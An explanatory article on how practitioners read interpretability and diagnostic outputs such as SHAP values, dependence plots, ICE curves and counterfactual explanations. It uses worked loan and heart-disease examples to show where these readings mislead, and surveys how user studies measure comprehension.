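# How practitioners read the outputs of interpretability and diagnostic tools, and what helps them read correctly

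## What do interpretability and diagnostic tools show, and what counts as reading them correctly?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases how to make predictions about new ones. A bank might train one on old loans and use it to score new applicants. The rules a model learns are often too complicated for anyone to follow directly, so people who work with models rely on software that summarises them. Interpretability tools describe how a model arrives at its predictions, while diagnostic tools show how well it performs and where it fails. People then have to read the outputs of these tools, which may be plots, scores, tables, labels or short texts.

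A plot can represent a model accurately and still leave the reader with a false belief. This matters most when the reader is a practitioner (someone who builds, tests, audits or deploys models for work), because practitioners use such outputs to decide whether a model is fit for use.

### One loan model and its outputs

Suppose a bank's model scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to repay, and the bank lends at 50 or above. The model uses three features (pieces of information about the applicant): age, income and account balance. The applicant in this example comes from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). She is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and the bank has turned her down. The scores that follow are invented, but they are consistent with one another, so each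 output can be used to check the others.

Suppose the model is a generalized additive model (GAM), which has one curve for each feature and adds up the values from the curves. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a documentation page for a popular GAM tool, compares each curve to a lookup table, where a reader finds the applicant's value on the horizontal axis and reads the points off the vertical one. On the balance curve, $4,000 might sit at −17 and $14,000 at −8. The prediction is exactly the sum of a fixed starting number, the points from all the curves, and any terms the tool adds for pairs of features. InterpretML's *Group Importances* works through a medical case in which the starting number is 151.9 and the sum is 188.50. When a model predicts yes or no instead of a score, InterpretML gives the points as logarithms of odds, so +1 does not mean one percentage point.

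Most models are not simple sums of curves. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes a single prediction from any model and divides it among the features:

prediction = average prediction + sum of the features' SHAP values

Suppose the bank's average prediction is 55, and the refused applicant's SHAP values are −2 for age, +6 for income and −17 for balance. Her score is then 55 − 2 + 6 − 17 = 42, eight points short of a loan. The −17 is also the height of the balance curve at $4,000, because SHAP values equal curve heights in a purely additive model whose curves average zero.

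To calculate its values, SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes. In a model that is not additive, the order matters, so SHAP averages over all orders. For example, a model might add a bonus of 10 points when an applicant's income and balance both exceed some limit, where half of all applicants exceed each limit, independently of the other. The expected bonus for an unknown applicant is 2.5. It rises to 5 when her income is revealed to be above the limit, and to 10 when her balance is too, so income is credited with 2.5 and balance with 5. If balance is revealed first, the credits swap. SHAP gives each feature the average, 3.75, and these two shares plus the initial 2.5 add up to the full 10. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of this additive kind satisfies three reasonable-looking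 conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't settle how to calculate the expected prediction when some features are unknown, and that the SHAP values depend on that choice.

A bar chart of SHAP values can show a single case or the whole model, and the two kinds look alike. For a single case, SHAP's software draws a "waterfall" that starts at the average prediction and moves right or left with each feature until it reaches the applicant's score. In a whole-model chart, each bar gives the average size of a feature's contribution over many cases, ignoring its sign. If balance lowers one applicant's score by 17 points and raises another's by 17, its average size is 17, not zero. GAM tools also draw whole-model charts, and the ranking can change with how each feature's contributions are summarised.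 In InterpretML's medical example, blood pressure ranks below a blood measurement called s5 by average contribution (11.4 against 17.1) but above it by the distance between the highest and lowest points of the curve (70.3 against 63.6).

A dependence plot has a dot for every applicant, with balance on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. The refused applicant is the dot at $4,000 and −17. In the bank's GAM, all the dots fall on one line, which is the balance curve again. With other models the dots usually form a cloud, because the SHAP value of balance can also depend on an applicant's age and income. Günther and colleagues show such a cloud for a heart-disease model, where most patients aged about 43 have SHAP values for age between −0.3 and −0.1.

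An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the prediction itself on the vertical axis. The software holds one applicant's age and income fixed and recalculates her score at different balances, giving, for example, 42 at $4,000 and 51 at $14,000. The average of everyone's ICE curves is a partial dependence plot, an older and more common output. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed the individual curves because the average can hide differences between cases. In their simulated data, a feature raised the outcome for about half the cases and lowered it equally steeply for the rest. The average line was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect, while the individual curves rose and fell sharply.

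The bank could also send the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearby case, usually with few changes, that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced this form. For this applicant, the change is to raise her balance to $14,000. She would then lose 8 points for her balance instead of 17, and her score would be 51, enough to change the decision.

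A confusion matrix is a diagnostic output, and it contains nothing about age, income or balance. It compares the model's predictions with what happened, here for 1,000 old loans:

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted repayment | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Model predicted default | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The table's rows group loans by what the model predicted, and its columns group them by what borrowers did. Google's course page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the same layout. The same 40 loans are therefore 6% of their row, the loans the model would have approved, and 20% of their column, the loans that went bad. All these counts are for a single cut-off score. If the bank raised the cut-off to 60, it would generally approve fewer bad borrowers but also fewer good ones.

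Language models need other tools because their inputs are text rather than a short list of features. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of directions, also called features, each active on few inputs. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows one that responds to sports statistics in news articles. Such features often get their short labels from a second language model. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this second model receives ten documents that activate the feature and ten that do not, and generates a hypothesis about what separates them.

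### Three ways to go wrong

Between a model and a decision about it, an error can come from the output, from the reading or from the action.

An unfaithful output misdescribes the model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) deliberately created such outputs for an experiment with data scientists by rearranging the feature names on bar charts so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important. Even someone who reads such a chart correctly will be misinformed. Labels on sparse autoencoder features carry a similar risk, and Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat every label as a hypothesis that needs testing. Even if a label accurately predicts when a feature becomes active, an account of the model built on that feature may fail to identify the computations the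 model uses, so they treat these as separate tests.

A reader can also understand an output and still act badly. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes insights about a model from the actions that people take in response. Some of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied noticed suspicious things about a model but still leaned towards deploying it. Deadlines, habit or faith in a good accuracy figure could each lead to this, and a clearer plot would not fix any of them.

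The subject here is misreading, where the output is faithful but the reader draws a false conclusion from it. It needs separate treatment because a more exact algorithm doesn't help a person who misunderstands exact numbers. Misreading is hard to distinguish from an unfaithful output or a wrong priority. If a bank deploys a bad model after looking at a SHAP chart, the chart may have been wrong, the readers may have misread it, or they may have understood it and had the wrong priorities. The only way to find out is to ask them what they took the chart to mean.

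### What counts as a correct reading

To read an output correctly, a reader must be able to state what it shows and recognise what it does not show. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) define correct interpretation this way in *Explanation Navigator*. They asked nine people with no formal training in machine learning four questions about one applicant to a credit model, and showed them three outputs one at a time. The study illustrates the second requirement because no single output could answer all four questions.

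| Question about the applicant | SHAP values | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the current value of a feature raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the score rise or fall if that value went up? | No | No | Yes |
| What could the applicant change to reach a given score? | No | Yes | Yes |

All nine correctly saw that a negative SHAP value meant a negative impact on the current score. Four of them also used the values to answer the third question. One reasoned that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". But a SHAP value compares the refused applicant's prediction with an average, and doesn't show whether her score would rise or fall if a feature's value changed. This intuitive reasoning is therefore unreliable, though it would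 have given the right answer for her balance.

The documentation page for SHAP's *waterfall plot* gives an example from a model that estimates whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One person's capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the estimate. The dependence plot for the same model shows that small gains lower the estimate more than no gain at all, which suggests that removing the gain might raise it. A larger gain might also raise it, but someone who saw only the waterfall plot could conclude that the gain was too small and overlook the option of having none. The page warns that a plot of a single case cannot show what changing the capital gain would do.

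Readers with the second ability can still use more than one chart. A data scientist who also has the bank's balance curve open can use it to say what a larger balance would do, but would be wrong to treat the −17 as evidence for that. Some information missing from an output also matters more than other information. Whether a SHAP value can stand in for the effect of a change depends on the model, so a reader who knows the conditions under which it can may rightly conclude more than one who doesn't.

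### Who the readers are

Data scientists probably look at more of these outputs than anyone else, largely to find faults. When Kaur and colleagues interviewed six of them at a large technology company, most of the recurring problems concerned data, such as filled-in missing values, duplicate categories, and the same information entered under two names. A GAM curve or a dependence plot can expose these problems. Auditors want to know whether a model is safe or fair enough to use, and they may examine its internals as well as its error rates. Orgad and colleagues mention that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its language model Claude during a safety audit. Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoder features to study which concepts a language model represents, and edit those features to see how its behaviour changes.

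The European Union's AI Act uses the term "deployers" for doctors, loan officers and other professionals who use a model someone else built. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who gets a heart-disease prediction with its SHAP values and has to decide whether to trust it. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those inside certain regulated products. A refused loan applicant is also a reader, though a lay one. She wants to know what to do next, while a data scientist may have a different question about the same chart, so findings about lay readers may not apply to practitioners.

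Practitioners make similar mistakes. Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They had first replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average in the data, as a hurried analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model learned to associate being 38 with a high income, so the curve showing how age affected its predictions had a spike there. One participant noticed that 38 had the strongest positive influence and added: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". This was accurate about the model, but the curve could not show why the spike existed, or whether 38-year-olds outside the data earn more than 37-year-olds. If a bank had filled in the missing ages on its repaid loans in the same way, a reader who thought the spike made sense could approve a model that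 accepts some applicants at 38 and rejects them at 39.

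## Which conclusions does a feature-importance plot support?

A SHAP value measures how far one feature moved one person's prediction away from the average prediction. Most readers also want to learn from it how the model treats similar people, how the prediction would change if the feature changed, or what the feature does in the world. Each of these conclusions is sound for some models and wrong for others, and a reader can't tell which from one person's SHAP values alone. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists interactions between features, dependence between features and unjustified causal readings among the causes of wrong conclusions. Most results on exactly when the three conclusions above are sound are more recent.

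### From one person to similar people

Take a 43-year-old heart patient whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. A doctor may assume that similar patients have similar values. Günther and colleagues turned this assumption into a definition. A patient's SHAP values are locally stable if, for every feature j and every person x in some region around the patient,

|SHAP value of j for x − SHAP value of j for the patient| ≤ ε<sub>j</sub>

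where ε<sub>j</sub> is a tolerance chosen for that feature. "Similar" can be broader than it sounds. Günther and colleagues built their regions from a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, and one such region covered men aged 29 to 62.

SHAP values can be stable only if the model's predictions are. Since the values add up to the prediction, no prediction within the region can differ from the patient's by more than the sum of the tolerances. If the patient's predicted risk is 70% and the tolerances add up to 20 points, everyone in the region has a predicted risk between 50% and 90%. So if a model gives close neighbours very different predictions, at least one SHAP value must jump between them. Günther and colleagues found such jumps in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) whose trees could grow to any depth. Among one patient's neighbours, people of nearly the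 same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. A doctor who saw only one patient's bar chart could not notice this, but a dependence plot makes it obvious.

Günther and colleagues also proved that locally stable SHAP values are "informative", meaning roughly that they narrow down how the model behaves by more than the prediction alone does. This is a weak guarantee. For the patient at 70%, the proof holds as long as the tolerances add up to less than 70 points, and a total close to 70 would allow a neighbour's predicted risk to be almost anything. A doctor therefore needs to know how large the tolerances are.

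### From a value to a change

Suppose a lender's model uses a single feature, the number of credit cards a person has, and that its three possible values are equally common:

| Credit cards | Score | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | −10 |
| Two | 60 | +20 |
| Six | 30 | −10 |

The average score is 40, so each SHAP value is the score minus 40. The person with no cards and the person with six both have a SHAP value of −10, but the first would raise their score by getting cards and the second by giving some up. Even though the model is very simple and the SHAP values are exact and stable, they don't show whether having more cards or fewer would raise a person's score.

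A dependence plot fixes this problem because it shows all three values and the peak in the middle. But it can also mislead when a model uses two features. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from age (young or old) and angina, a type of chest pain (absent or present), and all four combinations are equally common. The second column below shows its risk scores, which average 29.

| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of angina |
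|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no angina | 10 | −7 | −12 |
| Old, no angina | 30 | +7 | −6 |
| Young, angina | 40 | −1 | +12 |
| Old, angina | 36 | +1 | +6 |

These are interventional SHAP values, the common kind, for which the software fills in unknown features with values drawn from the whole dataset. For the young patient with angina, each feature's SHAP value is its average contribution over the two possible orders. If age comes first, the expected risk goes from 29 to 25, the average for young patients, so age contributes −4. If angina comes first, the expected risk goes from 29 to 38, and learning that the patient is young then raises it to 40, so age contributes +2. The average for age is −1. Angina contributes +15 in the first order and +9 in the second, for an average of +12. Adding both averages to the starting value gives 29 − 1 + 12 = 40, the patient's predicted risk.

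The dependence plot for age has dots at −7 and −1 above "young" and at +1 and +7 above "old", so the SHAP value of age rises for everyone. But among patients with angina, the predicted risk falls with age, from 40 to 36. For these patients, the SHAP value of age goes up by 2 while that of angina goes down by 6, and the plot for age shows only the increase. An ICE curve for a patient with angina would show the fall in predicted risk.

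The same thing happens with real data. Günther and colleagues trained a model made of 100 shallow trees on records of heart patients, then plotted the SHAP values for age for one patient and that patient's 50 nearest neighbours. The SHAP values rose with age, but when they recalculated the patient's prediction at different ages, it fell as age increased.

Even experts can easily misread these plots. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues tell readers that if the dots follow an increasing pattern, a larger value of the feature means a higher prediction. That may be roughly true of the model in their example, because its trees are only two splits deep, which limits how features can interact. But it is false as a general rule, and it appears in an article otherwise devoted to warning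 against reading too much into these plots.

### Additive and nearly additive models

The rule does hold for additive models such as the bank's GAM. If only age changes, only the age term changes, so the prediction changes by exactly as much as the SHAP value of age. Conversely, if each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model is additive, because the prediction is the average prediction plus the SHAP values.

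Few models outside the GAM family are exactly additive. Günther and colleagues therefore asked what happens when one is close, at least among patients similar to the one in question. Their measure is the vertical thickness of the cloud in a dependence plot. For each value of a feature, take the people who have that value and calculate the variance of their SHAP values for the feature, then average these variances over the region. If the result is at most ε for every one of the d features, their theorem says that some additive model matches the real one across the region with

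mean squared error ≤ d²ε

The curves of this additive model run through the middle of each cloud.

In the angina example, the additive model's error is as large as the theorem allows. Young patients have SHAP values for age of −7 and −1, each 3 away from their mean of −4, so the variance is 9. The variance is also 9 for old patients, and for angina whether absent or present. With ε = 9 and d = 2, the bound on the squared error is 36. The matching additive model has an age curve that goes from −4 to +4 and an angina curve that goes from −9 to +9. It predicts 16 and 24 for young and old patients without angina, and 34 and 42 for those with it. The true values are 10, 30, 40 and 36, so each prediction is off by 6 and the squared error is 36. According to the additive model, ageing adds 8 points of risk, but it actually adds 20 points without angina and subtracts 4 with it.

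Taking square roots shows that the typical error is at most the number of features times the typical thickness of the clouds. For ten features and a thickness of 3 points, that is 30 points on a scale of 100, which guarantees very little. This is a worst case, and an analyst can measure the real error by fitting the additive model and comparing its predictions with the original ones. That error is still an average over a region, so it could be larger for a particular patient. It is also an error in the level of the prediction, not its direction, so the prediction can fall where the plot rises gently.

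The theorem also needs the cloud for *every* feature to be thin. If the plot includes only the patients with angina, the dots for age lie at −1 and +1 with no spread, so the age plot looks trustworthy. But the plot for angina does have spread, because patients with the same symptom have values of 12 and 6. A reader who wants to know what a change in age would do therefore has to check the plots of all the other features too.

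Günther and colleagues proved a partial converse: if a model never differs from some additive model by more than ε, the average variance in each of its dependence plots is at most 4ε². Nearly additive models therefore produce thin clouds. Whether the natural reading works can also differ between patients for the same model. Readers of the plot for the model of 100 shallow trees would misjudge one patient, but the model was close to additive around another, for whom the plot gave roughly the right answer. This fairly defends SHAP against the charge that it is useless for complex models, but the defence depends on someone doing the check. Günther and colleagues propose that the tool's provider do it and print the result on an "explanation card" next to the plot.

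### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is strictly a fact about a single point, though it seems safer because it names a change and the decision that would follow. The explanation given to the refused loan applicant applies to a person of 32 with an income of $50,000 and a balance of exactly $14,000. Günther and colleagues describe how she might try to act on it by getting a raise to $55,000, saving $5,000 a year and reapplying at 34. Her age and income will no longer match that point, so she is relying on assumptions about the model that the explanation doesn't support.

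One such assumption is monotonicity, which means that if $14,000 is enough, then $15,000 is too. This can fail even where it seems obvious. In an example that Günther and colleagues built from American census data, the advice from a model was that a person with a bachelor's degree should get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. Working more hours would also have been fine, but the advice no longer held if the person's education went beyond a master's.

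She also assumes that the counterfactual is stable, meaning that she would still be accepted if her other features changed slightly. Formally, each feature must have a range around its suggested value, and the model must accept everyone whose features all fall within those ranges. Her new score would be only one point above the bank's cut-off. If the age curve drops by more than one point between 32 and 34, and the raise doesn't make up for it, she will save for two years and be refused again.

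A different kind of stability matters to an auditor or loan officer who wants to generalise from this applicant's case to others. The explanation is stable around the input if everyone in some box around her *present* position is refused but would be accepted after the same change, here an extra $10,000.

Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative about the model, and that one with neither is not, if the model could be any continuous function. Monotonicity alone isn't enough, because it only covers people who match the suggested point in every other respect, and continuous data contains practically no such people. As with SHAP, a box of any size satisfies the theorem, including one so small that no applicant could fall inside it.

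### What the number is relative to

SHAP values depend partly on choices the analyst makes before plotting them, and most plots don't show these choices.

A SHAP value depends on the reference group. Applicants who have been refused a loan might rather know how they differ from accepted applicants than from the average applicant. Bucur (2025), in a talk on Shapley values, mentions a variant by Watson that allows this by changing the reference group. In an additive model, each SHAP value is the height of the person's curve minus the average height in the reference group. The refused applicant's value for age was −2. If accepted applicants average −5 on the age curve, her value becomes +3 when she is compared with them. Both values are correct for their own comparisons. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the general point that a method isn't at fault for giving different answers to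 different comparisons, as long as the analyst reports which comparison was used.

SHAP values also differ in how they treat correlated features. Suppose a model uses only income, but balance rises and falls exactly in step with income in the data. Interventional SHAP values give balance no credit, because changing it never changes the prediction. Conditional SHAP values fill in the unknown features from people who share the known ones, so learning the balance reveals the income, and each feature gets half the credit. The interventional version suits someone who wants to know what the model uses, but it evaluates the model on people who can't exist, such as a high earner with a low earner's balance, and the model's behaviour there may be arbitrary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still recommends it as the default for tree-based models, with a discussion of the conditional values where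 the correlation is meaningful.

SHAP values also depend on how the data is encoded. Suppose the lender's analyst replaces the number of credit cards with a simpler feature, whether a person has any, and retrains the model. If the old scores matched the repayment rates in the data, people without cards still get 30, and everyone else now gets 45, the average of 60 and 30. The SHAP values become −10 and +5. The value for the person with six cards has changed from −10 to +5, even though that person still has six cards.

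Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how much grouping a feature's values can change its importance ranking. They trained models on census records of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000, then retrained them with age grouped into ranges in various ways. For some people, age moved as much as 20 places in the ranking of features. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places.

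Those were new models, so it is unsurprising that their explanations changed. Hwang and colleagues got similar results without retraining, which is more worrying for auditors. They kept one model fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP, replacing each person's age with the median age of a range. For one person, the size of the SHAP value for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth in the feature ranking. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero. At least 98% of the explanations with merged racial categories still added up to the model's original decision, so checking the sum would rarely have exposed the change.

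An auditor who sees a low bar for race and concludes that the model ignores race may be wrong for either of two reasons. If the model was trained on merged racial categories, the plot describes the model accurately but can't show what race would have contributed with finer categories. If someone merged the categories after training, the plot shows how the model responds to altered inputs, so the error is in the plot rather than in the auditor's reading of it.

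### From the model to the world

Even when a plot correctly shows how a change would affect the prediction, the change may not affect the outcome. In the bank's additive model, the refused applicant could raise her score from 42 to 51 by borrowing $10,000 from a relative for a day, but she would be no more likely to repay a loan.

Dillon and colleagues illustrate this with a company that wants to keep its subscribers. They simulated 10,000 customers, trained a model to predict who would renew, and compared the SHAP plots with the true effects, which they knew because they had written the simulation.

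| Feature | As it increases, the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Rises | None |
| Discount | Falls | Slightly positive |
| Advertising spending | Rises | None |
| State of the economy | Rises | Positive |

Customers who need the product use it more, run into and report more bugs, and renew. The sales staff give the biggest discounts to customers who seem least interested. The model has no data on need, so it uses bug reports and discounts as signs of it. These signs predict renewal well, and Dillon and colleagues point out that a finance team forecasting revenue has no reason to object to them. But a manager who read the plot as advice on increasing renewals would wrongly conclude that the company should add bugs and cancel discounts.

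The false conclusion that advertising increases renewals is more dangerous than the one about bugs, which few managers would believe. The company spends more on advertising to heavy users and to customers with a recent upgrade, who tend to renew anyway. Usage and upgrades are recorded in the data, so a statistical method called double machine learning can adjust for them. It predicts both advertising and renewal from these factors, then tests whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. It found no evidence that advertising had an effect. The same adjustment can't be made for customers' need for the product, because nobody measured it.

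The economy is the only feature in the table whose importance can be read causally, because it varies independently of the other features and of any unmeasured variables. Features in observational data are rarely this independent, but a company could make discounts independent by assigning them at random.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports three causal misreadings from published applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that increasing the feature by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value, and that a feature with a larger SHAP value matters more for the underlying phenomenon. It doesn't name the papers, so it is hard to judge how common these misreadings are. They also aren't equally bad. The first is true in a sense, because interventional SHAP values come from changing the model's inputs and recording what happens. The second is simply a mistake. The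 refused applicant's −17 for balance is not the effect of one more dollar, or of any other particular amount.

Some applied researchers warn against reading SHAP importance as causal. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, says that a high SHAP importance for embryo quality or a woman's age is not evidence that changing it would change the chance of a birth. Others give the warning but use terms that undermine it. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, notes that SHAP "does not infer causality" but labels its dependence plots "marginal effect". In statistics, that term usually means the change in a prediction when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. A dependence plot shows this only if the model is additive.

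A feature with no connection to the outcome can even get a SHAP value with a misleading sign. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose starts at 85, each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4, and diabetes adds 40, plus random noise. A reading of 125 is normal for a healthy person who has eaten 100 grams of carbohydrate, but on an empty stomach it suggests diabetes. For the same glucose reading, a good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes risk when breakfast was large, and carbohydrates get negative SHAP values, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes. Statisticians call this collider bias, which occurs when two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known.

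Martin and Haufe's remedy is to calculate each feature's importance as if someone had set the other features by hand instead of observing them. A glucose level that someone has set carries no information about diabetes, so carbohydrates get an importance of zero. The analyst needs to know what causes what, and the number of models to fit grows quickly with the number of features.

Several other variants use causal knowledge, and their results differ. Martin and Haufe calculated that "causal Shapley values", an earlier proposal by Heskes and colleagues, still give carbohydrates a negative value in the breakfast example. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal SHAP* that this method needs a complete causal diagram, while another, asymmetric Shapley values, can work with a partial one. Their own method estimates the diagram from the data, then scales each feature's value by the strength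 of its estimated effect on the outcome, so a feature with no causal path to the outcome gets zero. The algorithm that draws the diagram normally assumes no hidden common causes, and the subscribers' unmeasured need for the product would violate this assumption.

Causal SHAP can also hide faults from practitioners who are looking for them. The subscription model relies on advertising spending, and will make bad forecasts if the company changes how it advertises. Ordinary SHAP values show that reliance. Causal SHAP, given the correct diagram, would set the value for advertising to zero, so the person checking the model would not see the problem.

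## How are correct reading, clarity and mental load measured?

To find out whether someone has read an output correctly, researchers have to ask questions with known answers, including some that can't be answered from the output. In many studies, researchers instead ask readers to rate how clear the output was or how hard they had to work to read it. These ratings are easy to collect, but a reader may misunderstand a plot and still rate it as clear.

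### Tests of comprehension

The easiest questions ask for a fact. One study covered by *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) asked participants which three factors had most influenced a cancer diagnosis. The review counts this as a test of understanding, but participants can pass it just by finding the three longest bars on a chart.

Describing an axis in their own words is a harder test for readers than multiple choice. Someone who writes that the vertical axis of a dependence plot is "the predicted risk" has confused it with an ICE curve. A multiple-choice question might miss this, because people can recognise a right answer that they couldn't have produced. But free answers take longer to mark, and hesitant people lose marks on them. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 human resources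 employees and 35 job seekers on a dashboard that shows whether a job-matching algorithm treats groups fairly. Six of the nine questions were open-ended. One participant gave insightful answers elsewhere but lost points for leaving out an explanation they weren't sure of.

In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output for new cases. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe several related tasks in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies. Readers may be asked to say how the prediction would change if one feature changed, alter a case until the model gives a particular output, or predict when the model will be wrong. The choice of task can change the result. In one experiment covered by the survey, asking people to alter cases revealed differences between explanations that forward simulation had missed.

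People can also predict a model well without being able to say how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 lay participants wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A short peak put a curve in class A and a short valley put it in class B, but random peaks and valleys of similar size surrounded that peak or valley. A heatmap marked the part of the curve the AI had used. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

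Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 right. Someone guessing would do that about once in 170 attempts, so these people had almost certainly learned something. Yet only 12 of them named peaks and valleys when asked what the AI used. Nine named a wrong pattern and two named none. One open question isn't enough to tell whether the other 11 had learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or knew the rule but couldn't put it into words.

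A comprehension test measures reading only if the researcher knows that the output is faithful. In a study by Baer and colleagues, readers who saw fully correct heatmaps scored 69% on average, where guessing gives 50%. Those heatmaps were faithful, so the errors came from the readers or from curves too noisy to classify. Baer and colleagues gave other groups heatmaps that they had shifted away from the right place. When only 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct, average scores fell to 54% and 53%. Low scores in those groups are not evidence of careless reading, because the heatmaps were misleading.

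Some tests have a more basic problem with their answer key. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants saw how three image classifiers explained the same five decisions, and had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers gave more reasonable explanations. Participants could therefore succeed by picking the classifier whose explanations looked most reasonable, but this strategy would mislead them if an inaccurate classifier's explanations looked good.

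Success at a practical task doesn't prove comprehension either. In the dashboard study, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most. Participants' scores on the comprehension test were low, with a median of 43% after using the dashboard, and did not predict who would succeed. The dashboard displays the worst-scoring groups prominently, so a participant could pick one out without knowing what the scores meant. Verheyden and colleagues expect harder tasks, such as trading one fairness measure off against another, to depend more on understanding, but they didn't test this.

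### Questions that the output cannot answer

A test can detect out-of-scope inferences only if it includes questions whose right answer is "cannot tell from this explanation". For example, it could show only the SHAP value of −10 for the person with six credit cards and ask whether a seventh card would raise the score.

Suppose that four of ten questions are answerable and six are not. A reader who never answers "cannot tell" gets all six of those wrong and can score at most 4/10, or 40%, however well they read the rest. But the total is also easy to misinterpret:

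| Reader | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers "cannot tell" | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 40% |
| Always answers "cannot tell" | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 60% |
| Tries to judge each question | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 60% |

The second reader scores higher than the first despite having learned nothing from the output, while the first has understood everything it shows. The total also depends on the mix of questions. If only two of the ten were unanswerable, the first reader could score 80%. Researchers therefore need to report scores on answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

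"Cannot tell" is also different from "I don't know", which Verheyden and colleagues offered in their multiple-choice questions to discourage guessing. A reader who chooses "I don't know" admits a gap in their own knowledge, while one who chooses "cannot tell" makes a claim about the output, which can be wrong. Offering "cannot tell" also hints that some questions have no answer. A data scientist looking at a plot at work gets no such hint, so the test may overestimate how often people notice an output's limits in practice.

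### How often researchers test comprehension

In the survey by Rong and colleagues, 25 of the 97 papers tested how well people understood the model, 22 asked people to rate their own understanding, and only nine did both. Eight papers looked at how well people understood the explanation itself, which is closer to measuring whether they can read an output. Five papers measured mental load, and only one of them also tested understanding of the model.

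These are already among the more careful studies, because only about a fifth of evaluations of explanation methods involve people at all, according to an estimate cited by Rong and colleagues. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites two other reviews that found heavy reliance on ratings of satisfaction, trust or confidence. Such ratings can be labelled "understanding". In the healthcare review, for example, the measurements under that label include agreement with the statement that a colour bar "is easy to interpret".

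### Ratings of clarity and usability

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale asks people whether an explanation is, for example, detailed enough, complete and helpful for understanding how the software works. Baer and colleagues note that researchers use it widely although nobody has validated it psychometrically, which would include checking that it measures what it is supposed to. According to *Beyond Satisfaction*, the explainability programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, did assess the content of nine questions about satisfaction. It calculated a "content validity ratio", which reflects how many experts consider a question essential to the subject. Even complete agreement among experts would not show that people's answers are related to how correctly they read an explanation.

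In the heatmap experiment, five items adapted from the scale correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly (at most 0.24) with how well people predicted the AI. Among people who saw fully correct heatmaps, the correlations with prediction were higher (0.28 to 0.43). But they were close to zero for those in this group who got fewer than 16 of 20 right, so the ratings were least informative about the people who most needed help. Even with the worst heatmaps, where the average score was close to guessing, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

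People use the System Usability Scale (SUS) to rate a whole tool rather than an explanation. They rate their agreement with ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable, from 1 to 5. Each answer earns up to four points, and the total is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100. Answering 3 throughout gives a score of 50, which is below the average of about 68. Scores above 80.3 count as "excellent". The SUS doesn't test whether people read a tool's output correctly, so a tool could score 100 even if every user drew a false conclusion from it.

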